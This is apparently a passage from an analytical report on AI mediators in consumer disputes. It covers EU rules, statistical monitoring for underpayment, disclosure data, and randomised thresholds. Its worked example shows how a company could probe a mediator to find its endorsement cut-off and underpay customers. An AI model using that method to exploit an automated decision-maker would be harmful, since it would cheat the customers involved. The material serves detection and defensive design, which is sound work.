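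Most AI mediators would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude software for procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. An AI arbitrator that analyses the merits would usually be high-risk, and having a human sign the award would not by itself change that.

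Mediation has exceptions. EU law lets the parties ask a court to make a mediated agreement enforceable, and a procedure that binds only the trader still has legal effects. The European Commission leaves these situations to national law, case by case. The guidelines also exclude AI tools that the parties use, so neither a consumer's assistant nor a company's program for studying the mediator would be high-risk under this point.

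The distinction makes sense if customers can judge a proposal for themselves. But the customer in the $400 example accepted $260 because a neutral mediator advised her to, and the mediator didn't need legal force to influence her.

The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, but Jones Day expects market regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). In a joint letter published by the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026), arbitration institutions asked the Commission to exclude bodies that only administer proceedings, including mediation, and have no power to "determine or influence the merits". A provider whose software proposes settlement terms would struggle to claim that it only administers proceedings.

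The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that they will apply to stand-alone systems in this category from 2 December 2027.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) revises the rules for bodies that resolve consumer disputes, including those that only bring the parties together to reach an agreement. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance and let them ask for a person to review the outcome. The directive defines decision-making to include actions that influence decisions about the outcome. That could cover an AI mediator that proposes terms, but the wording fits arbitration better. The new rules apply from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

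Neither right requires anyone to test the software. A human reviewer might notice the shortfall in the $400 example, but only if the customer asked for a review. The European Union expects national authorities to check dispute bodies when necessary, for example after justified complaints that point to a systematic problem. Customers who don't know they were underpaid are unlikely to ask for a review or complain.

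## What monitoring real outcomes can detect

An audit can show that a mediator is exploitable, but finding out whether any company has exploited it requires studying what real customers received. Outcome monitoring doesn't require anyone to guess the company's tactics in advance. Its main drawback is that it can't find anything until customers have lost money.

Settlement rates, the length of disputes and customer satisfaction are the easiest figures to collect, but on all three the mediator would seem to improve just as the company began to underpay its customers. In the $400 example, four of the company's first seven disputes went to a hearing while it searched for the mediator's cut-off. After that, every dispute settled, and the company underpaid each customer by $60. The settlement rate rose from 43 to 100 per cent, and disputes ended sooner. Customers might be satisfied too, since they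 couldn't see what they had lost.

A better measure is the amount the customer received divided by an independent estimate of what the claim was worth. If each claim is worth $320, a company that offers the full amount and one that offers $260 may both settle every dispute, but the second company's customers get only 81 per cent of what their claims are worth. The estimate can't come from the mediator, because it already treats $260 as reasonable.

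### What learning would look like

Suppose a large company consistently pays 90 per cent of what claims merit, from its first dispute with the mediator onwards, while small companies pay 100 per cent. The gap may deserve an investigation, but better lawyers could explain it, and a constant gap isn't a sign of learning. If the large company's payments instead fell from 100 to 81 per cent of what claims merit as its disputes accumulated, learning would be a more likely explanation, because the company was already large and well represented at the start.

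A regression can separate the two patterns:

*y* = *α*ᵢ + *β* ln(*n*) + *γx* + *δ*ₜ + *ε*

Here *y* is the share of the merits that the customer received in one dispute. The company fixed effect *α*ᵢ is a separate constant for each company *i* that accounts for whatever stays the same about it, such as its size or industry. The number *n* is 1 for the company's first dispute with this mediator, 2 for its second and so on, and *β* measures learning. The logarithm allows for a company learning more from early disputes than from later ones. The term *x* contains recorded facts about the case, such as the type of claim, and *γ* is their effect. The constant *δ*ₜ for each month *t* accounts for anything that affects every company at once, such as a new law. The term *ε* is the remaining variation.

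A constant advantage lowers a company's *α* but doesn't affect *β*. If companies learn to pay less, *β* is negative. A value of −0.02, for example, means that the customer's share falls by about 1.4 percentage points each time the company's number of disputes doubles. The method works only if companies start at different times or build up disputes at different speeds. Otherwise, nobody could tell the effect of experience from changes over time that affect all companies.

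Chandrasekher and Horton's *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, which is marked as preliminary, reports a similar regression on 4,570 awards made by human arbitrators between 2010 and 2016. An "appearance counter" numbered each company's cases in order, so a company's fifth case in the data was given a 5. In the regression without a separate constant for each company, the consumer's chance of winning fell by about a tenth of a percentage point with each extra appearance, and the effect weakened as appearances mounted. The effect disappeared when those constants were added. Consumers did 21 percentage points worse against the 14 busiest companies, but there was no sign that companies did better in later cases than in earlier ones.

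This is the most direct evidence so far on whether companies improve with practice in arbitration, and it suggests that they don't. But many had arbitrated for years before 2010, so they may have learned most of what they needed before the data begin. Chandrasekher and Horton also note that companies' lawyers may have brought their own experience. And the regression covers only awards, which ended 31 per cent of the cases, while 47 per cent settled. If companies mainly learned which claims to settle, or for how much, the awards might not show it.

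An AI mediator would give researchers a cleaner starting point, because no company has any experience with it on the day it goes into service, unless the provider has let companies practise. Each major update would also offer a test. If a company had learned the old version's quirks, its customers should receive more just after the update, then less again as the company learns the new version. The company's size and lawyers wouldn't change on the day of the update, so they wouldn't explain the initial rise.

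A company can also learn too fast for this method to detect. In the $400 example, the first seven customers received $302.50 on average and everyone after them received $260. If payments have a standard deviation of $100, an average of seven is typically off by about $38, so a drop of $42.50 could easily be chance. Pooling 20 companies that all searched in the same way would give 140 early disputes and reduce the typical error to about $8, so a monitor could then see the drop. For a single company, the monitor would have to compare the $260 with the merits of the disputes.

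### How many disputes a monitor needs

To compare average payments in two groups of disputes, such as those with one company and those with all others, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference the monitor wants to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of payments after subtracting the merits. As in the company's own tests, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent two-sided test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The table uses a *σ* of $100 for payments, and the earlier formula for win rates.

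| Difference to detect | Disputes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Customers' win rate is 49% instead of 50% | about 39,000 |
| Customers' win rate is 45% instead of 50% | about 1,560 |
| Payments are $3 lower, merits known | about 17,400 |
| Payments are $60 lower, merits known | 44 |

Monitoring win rates requires so many disputes because win rates don't measure how much each customer won. It could miss the $400 example altogether, since every customer who accepts $260 has recovered some money and could be counted as winning.

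The monitor needs only 44 disputes in each group mainly because it has data on the merits of each claim. If it had only the payments, and these had a standard deviation of $1,000 because some claims were much larger than others, it would need about 4,400 disputes in each group to detect the $60 shortfall. If it had imperfect estimates of the merits, with errors that also had a standard deviation of $100, it would need only about 87.

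Small shortfalls are still hard to detect. If the marketplace paid each customer $3 less, a monitor would have to establish the merits of almost 35,000 disputes to have a good chance of noticing. That would probably cost more than the $150,000 the customers had lost in total.

### Watching many companies at once

If a regulator tests 1,000 honest companies at the 5 per cent level, about 25 will seem to underpay and another 25 to overpay by chance. The regulator could require stronger evidence, so that the chance of flagging even one honest company is only 5 per cent. It would then need about 133 disputes per group, instead of 44, to detect the $60 shortfall, which is still manageable. But if it repeats the test every month, false alarms will build up again.

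A change-point test suits continuous monitoring better, because it looks for the moment when a company's results shift. One common version keeps a running total for each company:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − $30)

Here *d*ₜ is the shortfall in the latest dispute whose merits the monitor has checked. The $30 is half the $60 shift the monitor is designed to detect. While the company pays what claims merit, *d*ₜ averages zero and the total keeps falling back to zero. If the company starts to underpay by $60, the total rises by about $30 a dispute until it crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm.

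With a standard deviation of $100 and roughly bell-shaped variation, a threshold of $1,000 would catch the shift after about 32 checked disputes on average. An honest company would set off a false alarm about once every 4,500 checked disputes. Raising the threshold to $1,500 would delay detection to about 48 disputes but reduce false alarms to about one in 90,000. If the regulator checked 100 disputes a year for each of the 1,000 companies, it could expect about 22 false alarms a year with the lower threshold and about one with the higher.

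Detection would take many more disputes than checks, because nobody would check every dispute. If the monitor checked 1 per cent of the company's disputes, 48 checks would take 4,800 disputes, and customers would have lost $288,000 by then. An alarm doesn't show why the results changed, but it does give an approximate date, which investigators can compare with software updates and changes in the company's refund policy.

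### Other reasons for results to change

If a company trains its staff to refund faulty goods immediately, fewer strong claims will reach mediation. Customers' win rate and average payment in mediation will fall, although customers as a whole are better off. Both measures will also fall if the marketplace starts selling second-hand electronics, where faults are harder to prove. Company fixed effects don't correct for either change, because they only account for differences between companies that stay constant over time.

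Controlling for the type of case helps only if someone has recorded the type. In Chandrasekher and Horton's data, the specific type of dispute was missing in almost half the cases. Comparing each payment with the merits of the claim is more reliable, since a weak claim that correctly ends in a small payment doesn't count as a shortfall.

Leaving out private settlements can make a company look worse or better than it is. It looks worse if it refunds strong claims in full before mediation, and better if it persuades customers to take $100 for a $320 claim before they reach the mediator.

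Customers who give up can distort the results even more. Suppose 100 customers have claims worth $320 each, and 80 settle for the full amount while 20 withdraw with nothing. The average across all 100 claims is $256, which is less than the $260 in the $400 example. A company could therefore exhaust some of its customers until they withdrew, and its settlements would still average 100 per cent of what the claims were worth.

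Monitors can't assume that every customer who withdraws a dispute received nothing, because some withdraw after the company has paid them privately. A short message asking the customer what happened would often show whether the company paid.

### Re-deciding a sample without seeing the result

Someone still has to estimate the merits. The independent reviewers who could check a mediator's training data could also do this, by deciding a random sample of finished disputes without knowing how they ended. They would see the claim, the evidence and the applicable rules, but not the parties' names, the offers, the mediator's messages or the final payment, because a reviewer who knows that a neutral mediator endorsed $260 may find that figure reasonable too.

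The sample should include disputes that were withdrawn or settled early. The provider should draw it only after the disputes end, so that a company can't treat the chosen cases differently. Two reviewers should decide some of the cases independently. If they often disagree by $200, an estimate based on a few cases won't be very reliable.

With the usual standard deviation of $100, 100 reviews would measure a company's average shortfall to within about $20, which is precise enough to detect a $60 shortfall but not a $10 one. Even if each review cost $100, all 100 would cost $10,000, compared with the roughly $3 million the company in the example saves over 50,000 disputes.

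If reviewers are consistently $20 too generous to consumers, every company will seem to underpay by $20. Comparing companies with one another removes this error, but it would also hide a cut-off that all of them had learned to exploit. A monitor therefore needs to compare companies both with one another and with the reviewers' figures. It also needs some reason to trust that those figures are about right on average, such as a check against court awards in similar cases.

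The file may also be misleading. If an insurer learned to submit only the records that helped its case, the reviewers would read the same incomplete file as the mediator and might approve the same low payment. For some of the sampled cases, reviewers should be able to ask both sides for more evidence. This would cost more, but they can't find what the company left out by rereading the file.

### What California requires

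Much of the research on consumer arbitration depends on Section 1281.96 of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2015). It requires private arbitration providers to publish a searchable report at least every quarter, listing each consumer arbitration from the past five years. Each entry gives the company's name, the type of dispute, the amounts claimed and awarded, how the case ended, and the arbitrator's name and fee. It also gives how many arbitrations and how many mediations the company has already had with the same provider, which is close to the data needed for the learning regression. According to Chandrasekher and Horton, providers have to include cases from outside California.

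The law is much less useful for studying mediation. It requires a count of a company's earlier mediations but not an entry for each one. If an arbitration case settles, the entry has to record the settlement but doesn't have to include the amount. In the $400 example, the public could see at most a long list of settlements.

The entries also contain no estimate of the merits, and some omit the size of the claim. An entry in *Consumer Arbitration Disclosures* (2024), from the Californian provider Judicate West, lists 433 previous cases for the healthcare company Kaiser but gives the amount claimed in the malpractice dispute as unknown. Another entry, in Judicate West's *Consumer Arbitration*, also gives the amount as unknown, for a claim against a company with no earlier cases. The next dispute on that page ended in a withdrawal, which could mean that the claimant gave up or received a payment.

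A 2019 amendment added aggregate figures on characteristics such as ethnicity and gender, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). For an AI mediator, the software version would be more useful. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a company's results changed because the company had learned something or because the provider had updated the mediator.

### What European dispute bodies report

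Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act created a different system for disputes with online platforms. A user who objects to a platform removing their post, or refusing to remove someone else's, can take the dispute to a certified independent body. Unlike a mediator, the body issues a decision, but unlike an ordinary arbitration award, the decision isn't binding. The platforms are still repeat players, though, and the bodies' reports show how hard it can be to interpret outcome figures.

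The act requires less detail than Californian law. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each body to report yearly to its regulator on the number of disputes, their outcomes, the average time taken and any difficulties. It doesn't require an entry for each case or separate figures for each platform, though some bodies publish more than they have to. The required reports alone therefore don't contain enough data for a learning regression.

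Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre made about 10,300 decisions, and users won 88 per cent of them. But 7,378 of those decisions went to the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. In the 2,907 cases where the centre could review the content, users won 59 per cent.

Another body, User Rights, reports equally varied figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the early reports from five bodies. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in how the system looks. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a still lower rate, based on European Commission figures.

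| Body or source | Disputes counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | resolved disputes at all bodies | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | decisions after reviewing content | 59% |
| User Rights | decisions after a full legal review | 72% |
| User Rights | all concluded proceedings | 84% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | all decisions, including defaults | 88% |

The bodies handle different disputes, and the figures cover different periods. The Commission's figure covers the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe. Even within a single body, the rate can change by 29 percentage points depending on whether it counts defaults. Anyone using the raw rate to judge whether platforms are learning could mistake a change in how often platforms send content for a change in how well they do.

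Missing content is especially common in disputes over suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes, but received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It upheld the suspension in about two-thirds of those decisions, so the thousands of disputes that users won by default don't show that the other suspensions were wrong.

A company can also limit what the record contains. In its first reporting period, the centre received no content from YouTube and decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since begun to send some. The missing content may not be part of a strategy, because platforms sometimes say they can't find it, and other bodies report technical problems. But losing by default does a platform little harm if it can ignore the decision.

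Many users who win a decision get nothing. At User Rights, users got the result they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and 53 per cent against LinkedIn, but in less than 7 per cent against Meta's platforms. These figures include "immediate remedies", where the platform corrects its decision early in the process. Such corrections ended 35.8 per cent of completed cases overall, but the rate ranged from about 2 per cent at one platform to more than half at another. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. A monitor of mediation would likewise need to check whether companies pay what they agreed to.

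The headphones dispute would fall under the EU's rules for consumer disputes instead. The EU now requires dispute bodies under these rules to publish activity reports every two years rather than every year, although member states can ask for them more often. The change reduces paperwork, but a company could learn a mediator's policy and exploit it in thousands of disputes before the next report.

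### Who gains from publication

Published records are most useful to whoever starts with the least data. Suppose a public register held 100,000 comparable disputes, including the marketplace's 50,000. The marketplace would have twice as much data, which would cut the typical error in its estimates by 29 per cent. An AI assistant that had collected 1,250 disputes from its own users would cut its error by 89 per cent.

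A customer with one dispute is unlikely to study a register, so the benefit depends on advisers doing it for her. Evidence from arbitration suggests that experienced advisers can help. Chandrasekher and Horton found that consumers did better with law firms that had handled a few cases than with no lawyer. Consumers whose firms appeared most often did worse, but the researchers trace this to one firm, World Law Group, which had filed many baseless claims. These findings don't show that public data made the good firms better, because those firms may have learned from their own cases.

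Companies would read the register too. Eder and colleagues encourage platforms to analyse trends in the dispute bodies' decisions and use them to adjust the thresholds of their automated moderation, so that they make fewer mistakes. The advice makes sense for that purpose, but a company could analyse published settlements in the same way to find the lowest offer that a mediator will endorse.

How much this helps companies depends on what the register contains. A list of every offer and the mediator's reply would let any company find the 65 per cent cut-off in an afternoon. A list comparing what each company paid with the reviewers' estimates of the merits would let an adviser see that the marketplace's customers usually receive 81 per cent of what their claims are worth, without showing other companies how to underpay. Researchers who need the offers and messages could use them under a duty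 of confidentiality.

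## What randomisation can and cannot do

A provider could try to prevent underpayment, rather than wait for monitoring to find it, by leaving part of the process to chance so that a company gains less from what it has learned. The provider could randomise the wording of the mediator's replies, the mediator's threshold for endorsing an offer, which of several mediators takes a case, or which cases a person reviews.

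Random wording is the easiest kind of randomisation to introduce, because language models already vary their replies, but it protects customers least. Suppose the choice of words raises or lowers each settlement by $20 at random. Losing $20 matters to a customer, but over 50,000 disputes the company's average payment typically moves by only about 9 cents. The noise slows the company's search for the best strategy, but once the company knows the averages, that strategy is the same as it would be without the noise.

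Noise added to a proposed amount also averages out. If a mediator proposes the midpoint between the two sides' figures and then adds or subtracts a random sum, a low offer still lowers the average proposal as much as before. A random threshold works differently, because an offer that falls just short sends the company to a hearing. The company must weigh a cheaper settlement against a higher risk of rejection, even when it knows the odds.

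### A random threshold in the $400 example

In the $400 example, the company learned to offer $260 for claims worth $320, because the mediator's threshold was fixed at 65 per cent. A rejected offer cost it $360, including $40 for the hearing.

Now suppose the mediator draws a new threshold for each dispute, with every value between 55 and 75 per cent equally likely. The average is still 65 per cent. The company makes one offer without knowing the draw, and the customer follows the mediator's advice.

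If the company offers a share *x* of the claim within that range, the chance that the mediator endorses the offer is

(*x* − 0.55) / 0.20 = 5*x* − 2.75

The company pays 400*x* dollars if the mediator endorses the offer and $360 if it doesn't, so its expected cost is

400*x*(5*x* − 2.75) + 360(3.75 − 5*x*) = 2000*x*² − 2900*x* + 1350

The slope of this curve is 4000*x* − 2900, which is zero at *x* = 0.725. The company's best offer is therefore $290. The mediator endorses that offer 87.5 per cent of the time, so the company's average cost is $298.75. Its old offer of $260 would now cost $310 on average, because half of those offers would end in a hearing.

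Customers receive 0.875 × $290 + 0.125 × $320 = $293.75 on average, instead of $260. The company still pays less than the $320 it would pay in good faith, but its saving falls from $60 to $21.25 per dispute. It can't do better by studying the mediator further, since $290 is already its best response to the whole distribution.

The result depends on how wide the range is.

| Threshold | Company's best offer | Disputes that go to a hearing | Average payment to customers | Company's saving per dispute |
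|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 65% | $260 | none | $260 | $60 |
| Drawn from 60–70% | $280 | none | $280 | $40 |
| Drawn from 55–75% | $290 | 12.5% | $293.75 | $21.25 |
| Drawn from 50–80% | $280 | 33% | $293.33 | $13.33 |
| Fixed at 75% | $300 | none | $300 | $20 |

With the narrow range, the company pays enough to clear every possible threshold. With the widest range, it saves less than in any other row, but customers don't gain because the money goes on hearings.

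A fixed threshold of 75 per cent gives customers more than any of the random thresholds, and a fixed threshold of 80 per cent would leave the company nothing to exploit. A provider that knows what these claims merit should simply raise the threshold, so the case for randomising it depends on the provider not knowing where to set it.

### What the gain depends on

In this calculation, the company makes only one offer. If it could make several, and the threshold stayed the same throughout the dispute, it could start at 55 per cent and raise its offer a little at a time until the mediator endorsed it. The average payment would fall back to about $260. Drawing a new threshold for every offer would be worse, because the company could repeat an offer of 56 per cent until the threshold was low enough for the mediator to endorse it, and settle for $224.

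The calculation also assumes that every customer whose offer the mediator rejects goes on to a hearing. If 20 per cent of them gave up instead, a rejection would cost the company only $288 on average. Its best offer would fall to $254, and the mediator would reject 57.5 per cent of these offers. Customers would receive about $255 on average, less than with the fixed threshold, and more than one in ten would receive nothing. The gain from randomising disappears once about 18 per cent give up.

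If half gave up, the company would do best to have every offer rejected. That would cost it $180 a dispute on average, whether the threshold was fixed or random.

The hearing has to be fair too. If it awarded only $250 for a claim worth $320, customers would receive about $252 on average with the random threshold. The $40 fee matters less, because with a fair hearing the average payment would still be $288.75 without it.

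A provider that randomises the threshold should therefore make the hearing the default. If customers have to fill in another form to get one, some of the people the threshold was meant to help will drop out.

### Randomness in strategic classification

In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy chooses between options at random, with probabilities set in advance. In Foster's matching game, an opponent can't gain by trying to predict a player who picks each option with probability one half. Randomness can also help in strategic classification, where it can leave people worse off if they game a rule.

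*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half of the applicants are qualified. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can give up 0.5 to look qualified. If the rule accepts only people who look qualified, everyone will look qualified, and the rule will be wrong half the time, just as it would be if it accepted everyone or nobody.

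Suppose the rule also accepts, at random, half of the applicants who look unqualified. Pretending now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 per cent. This gain is worth 0.5, which is no more than pretending costs, so nobody has a reason to pretend. The rule gives the correct result for all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75 per cent in total.

Braverman and Garg studied applicants who differ in only one feature. They measured a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming it. Under mild assumptions about costs, they proved that at least one of the most efficient rules is a random rule that gives nobody a reason to pretend.

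Such a rule is hard to stick to. Once everyone is honest, the decision-maker could accept only those who look qualified and be right every time, but applicants who expected this would start pretending again. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. In the $400 example, once the company has offered $290, the provider could avoid a hearing by endorsing the offer whatever the draw. If it did this regularly, the company would start to offer less. The provider would therefore have to fix the range in advance and let an outsider check the draws.

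Another option is to blur what the decision-maker sees. In Braverman and Garg's example, a fixed rule applied to blurred information also reaches 75 per cent accuracy. The provider in the $400 example could keep the 65 per cent threshold but show the mediator each offer with a random error of up to 10 percentage points either way. This has the same effect as drawing the threshold at random from between 55 and 75 per cent. Braverman and Garg think it is easier to hold an institution to limits on its information than to a promise to ignore what it knows.

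Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, removed the restriction to one feature. They point out that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because it could use the fixed rule every time. The random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules such that nobody can game both with the same change.

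Two mediators might meet the second condition if one relied on photographs and the other on delivery records. A company that learned to submit misleading photographs would influence only the first mediator. The $400 example doesn't meet the first condition, because a fixed threshold of 80 per cent produces no errors in it.

These results describe the best rule a designer could choose. A designer who has to learn the rule as cases arrive may do worse by hiding which rule was drawn at random. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compared a learner that reveals only the probabilities with one that announces the drawn rule before each applicant responds. In the worst case, the first learner makes more mistakes than the best fixed rule, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of applicants. The second learner can keep the gap growing more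 slowly than the number of applicants, so the average gap per applicant shrinks towards zero.

In the $400 example, by contrast, announcing the draw would be a mistake, because the company would offer exactly the drawn threshold each time and the average payment would return to $260. The two settings differ in what the designer knows and in the cost of gaming, so neither result shows whether a real mediator should hide its draws.

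Even announced randomness has limits. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies settings where some rule would decide every case correctly. It finds that randomness can reduce a learner's mistakes over a short series of cases, but over a long series it can't bring them below the known lower limit for learners that don't randomise.

A series counts as long once it reaches roughly *d*Δ² cases, where Δ is the largest number of changes available to any applicant and *d* measures the complexity of the possible rules. With *d* = 10 and Δ = 20, that is about 4,000 cases, although the theory leaves out constant factors. A provider whose users include one very large company could reach that number quickly.

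### Random selection for human review

A provider could also leave the mediator unchanged and have a person review some of the settlements. This review would change what customers receive, whereas the blind re-decisions used in monitoring only measure how much they lose.

Suppose the company still offers $260, and a reviewer checks a random share *q* of the settlements. When the reviewer finds an underpayment, the company has to pay the customer the full $320 and is charged $40. Compared with paying $320 from the start, its average saving is

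60(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 60 − 100*q*

The company gains from underpaying unless the reviewer checks at least 60 per cent of settlements, or 30,000 of its 50,000 disputes. Checking 5 per cent would be enough only if the charge were $1,140, nearly three times the customer's claim.

A cheaper approach is to use the sample to correct all of the company's settlements. If the average shortfall in 500 reviewed settlements was $60, and the company had to repay that amount to all 50,000 customers, it would gain nothing by underpaying them. The provider would need the company's agreement in advance, since a mediator can't normally reopen a settlement that both sides have accepted. A company that pays the provider's fees might refuse to agree.

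As with monitoring, the provider should draw the sample only after the company has made its last offer, and should include customers who gave up.

### Several mediators with the same weakness

Suppose a provider runs five mediators with fixed thresholds of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 per cent, and assigns each dispute to one at random. The company's best single offer is $280, and customers receive $288 on average. That is nearly as good for customers as the continuous draw, but it depends on the company not knowing which mediator it has. If the company could recognise each mediator's writing style before making an offer, it could match its offer to the threshold and pay $260 on average.

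The company also shouldn't be able to choose the mediator. In Egan and colleagues' model, investors received more when neither side had a say in who decided the case.

Randomly assigning disputes among several mediators helps only if the mediators have different weaknesses. If a tactic that saves a company $60 works on one of five mediators, it saves $12 per dispute on average. If it works on all five, it still saves $60. Mediators built on the same base model with different instructions may well share a weakness.

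Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

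On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. A provider that replaces five mediocre models with five excellent ones could therefore end up with less variety.

The names on the models aren't a reliable guide either. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

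The pattern is similar in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026). Some of this agreement may reflect the questions more than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will seem to agree too often if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement is expected from unrelated models.

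None of these studies tested whether a tactic that exploits one model also works on another. A provider could find out by training a simulated company against one of its mediators and then trying the same tactics on the other four.

### Treating like cases alike

With the random threshold in the $400 example, seven in eight customers receive $290 and one in eight receives $320 for identical claims, depending only on a number the software drew. Many people would call this unfair, and Braverman and Garg mention that the law sometimes requires identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

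A defender of the random threshold could answer that even the unlucky customers get $30 more than everyone got under the fixed one. That is a good answer as long as every rejected offer leads to a fair hearing. But if a fifth of the customers who reach that point give up, some of them lose everything because of the draw.

Courts also accept some chance. Many assign cases to judges at random, and judges often disagree about the same case, as Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) note in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. But each judge tries to reach the right result. A mediator with a random threshold may advise one customer to accept an offer that it would advise another to refuse, even though it assesses their claims the same way. Assigning each case at random to one of several mediators is closer to what courts do, provided that each mediator tries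 to assess the merits.

Jain and colleagues defend using lotteries to allocate scarce resources, such as kidneys and job interviews. If one patient has a 51 per cent chance of surviving a transplant and another has 49 per cent, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although her claim is almost as strong. They think a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would treat her more fairly.

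They don't extend this to every decision. They think randomising criminal verdicts would be unfair, because the court has to judge each defendant separately. A refund is more like a verdict than a donor kidney. Paying one customer what she is owed doesn't leave less for the next, so there is no need to choose between them by lot.

Human review, however, is scarce, so a lottery for it is much easier to defend. Jain and colleagues also suggest a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically and chance decides only among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss data on unemployment assistance meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lot among people near the cut-off reduced the share of places that went to such people by only 0.8 per cent.

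A provider could similarly send the most suspicious settlements straight to a reviewer and fill the remaining review slots at random. Every other settlement would need some chance of selection, or companies could learn which kinds are never checked.

Another argument for randomness is that repeating the same error everywhere may be worse than making a variety of errors. Jain and colleagues worry about systemic exclusion, where many decision-makers rely on similar software and all turn down the same people. If one AI mediator undervalues claims from customers who write hesitantly, a hesitant writer could lose out against her landlord, her insurer and the headphones marketplace. With different mediators, she would probably lose out less consistently.

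Mixing models may not spread the errors much, though. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings had been independent, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

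Spreading the errors doesn't change the chance that a customer who only ever has one dispute will get bad advice. If 10 per cent of customers get bad advice, her risk is 10 per cent whether or not they are always the same kind of customer. She benefits mainly because a company finds it harder to exploit errors that vary from one mediator to the next.

Randomness also makes the mediator's advice harder to explain. A customer who asks why she should refuse $290 deserves a reason based on her claim, not on a threshold that happened to be 74 per cent that day. If the provider randomly picks a mediator instead of a threshold, that mediator can at least explain how it assessed her evidence, although another might have assessed it differently.

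The provider can still let others check the procedure. It could publish the range of thresholds, record each draw before the company makes its offer, and show the draw to both sides when the dispute ends. Publishing the range would save the company from having to search for it, but the company still couldn't do better than offering $290. An auditor could also use the record of draws to check that the provider hadn't given its largest customers more than their share of the low thresholds.
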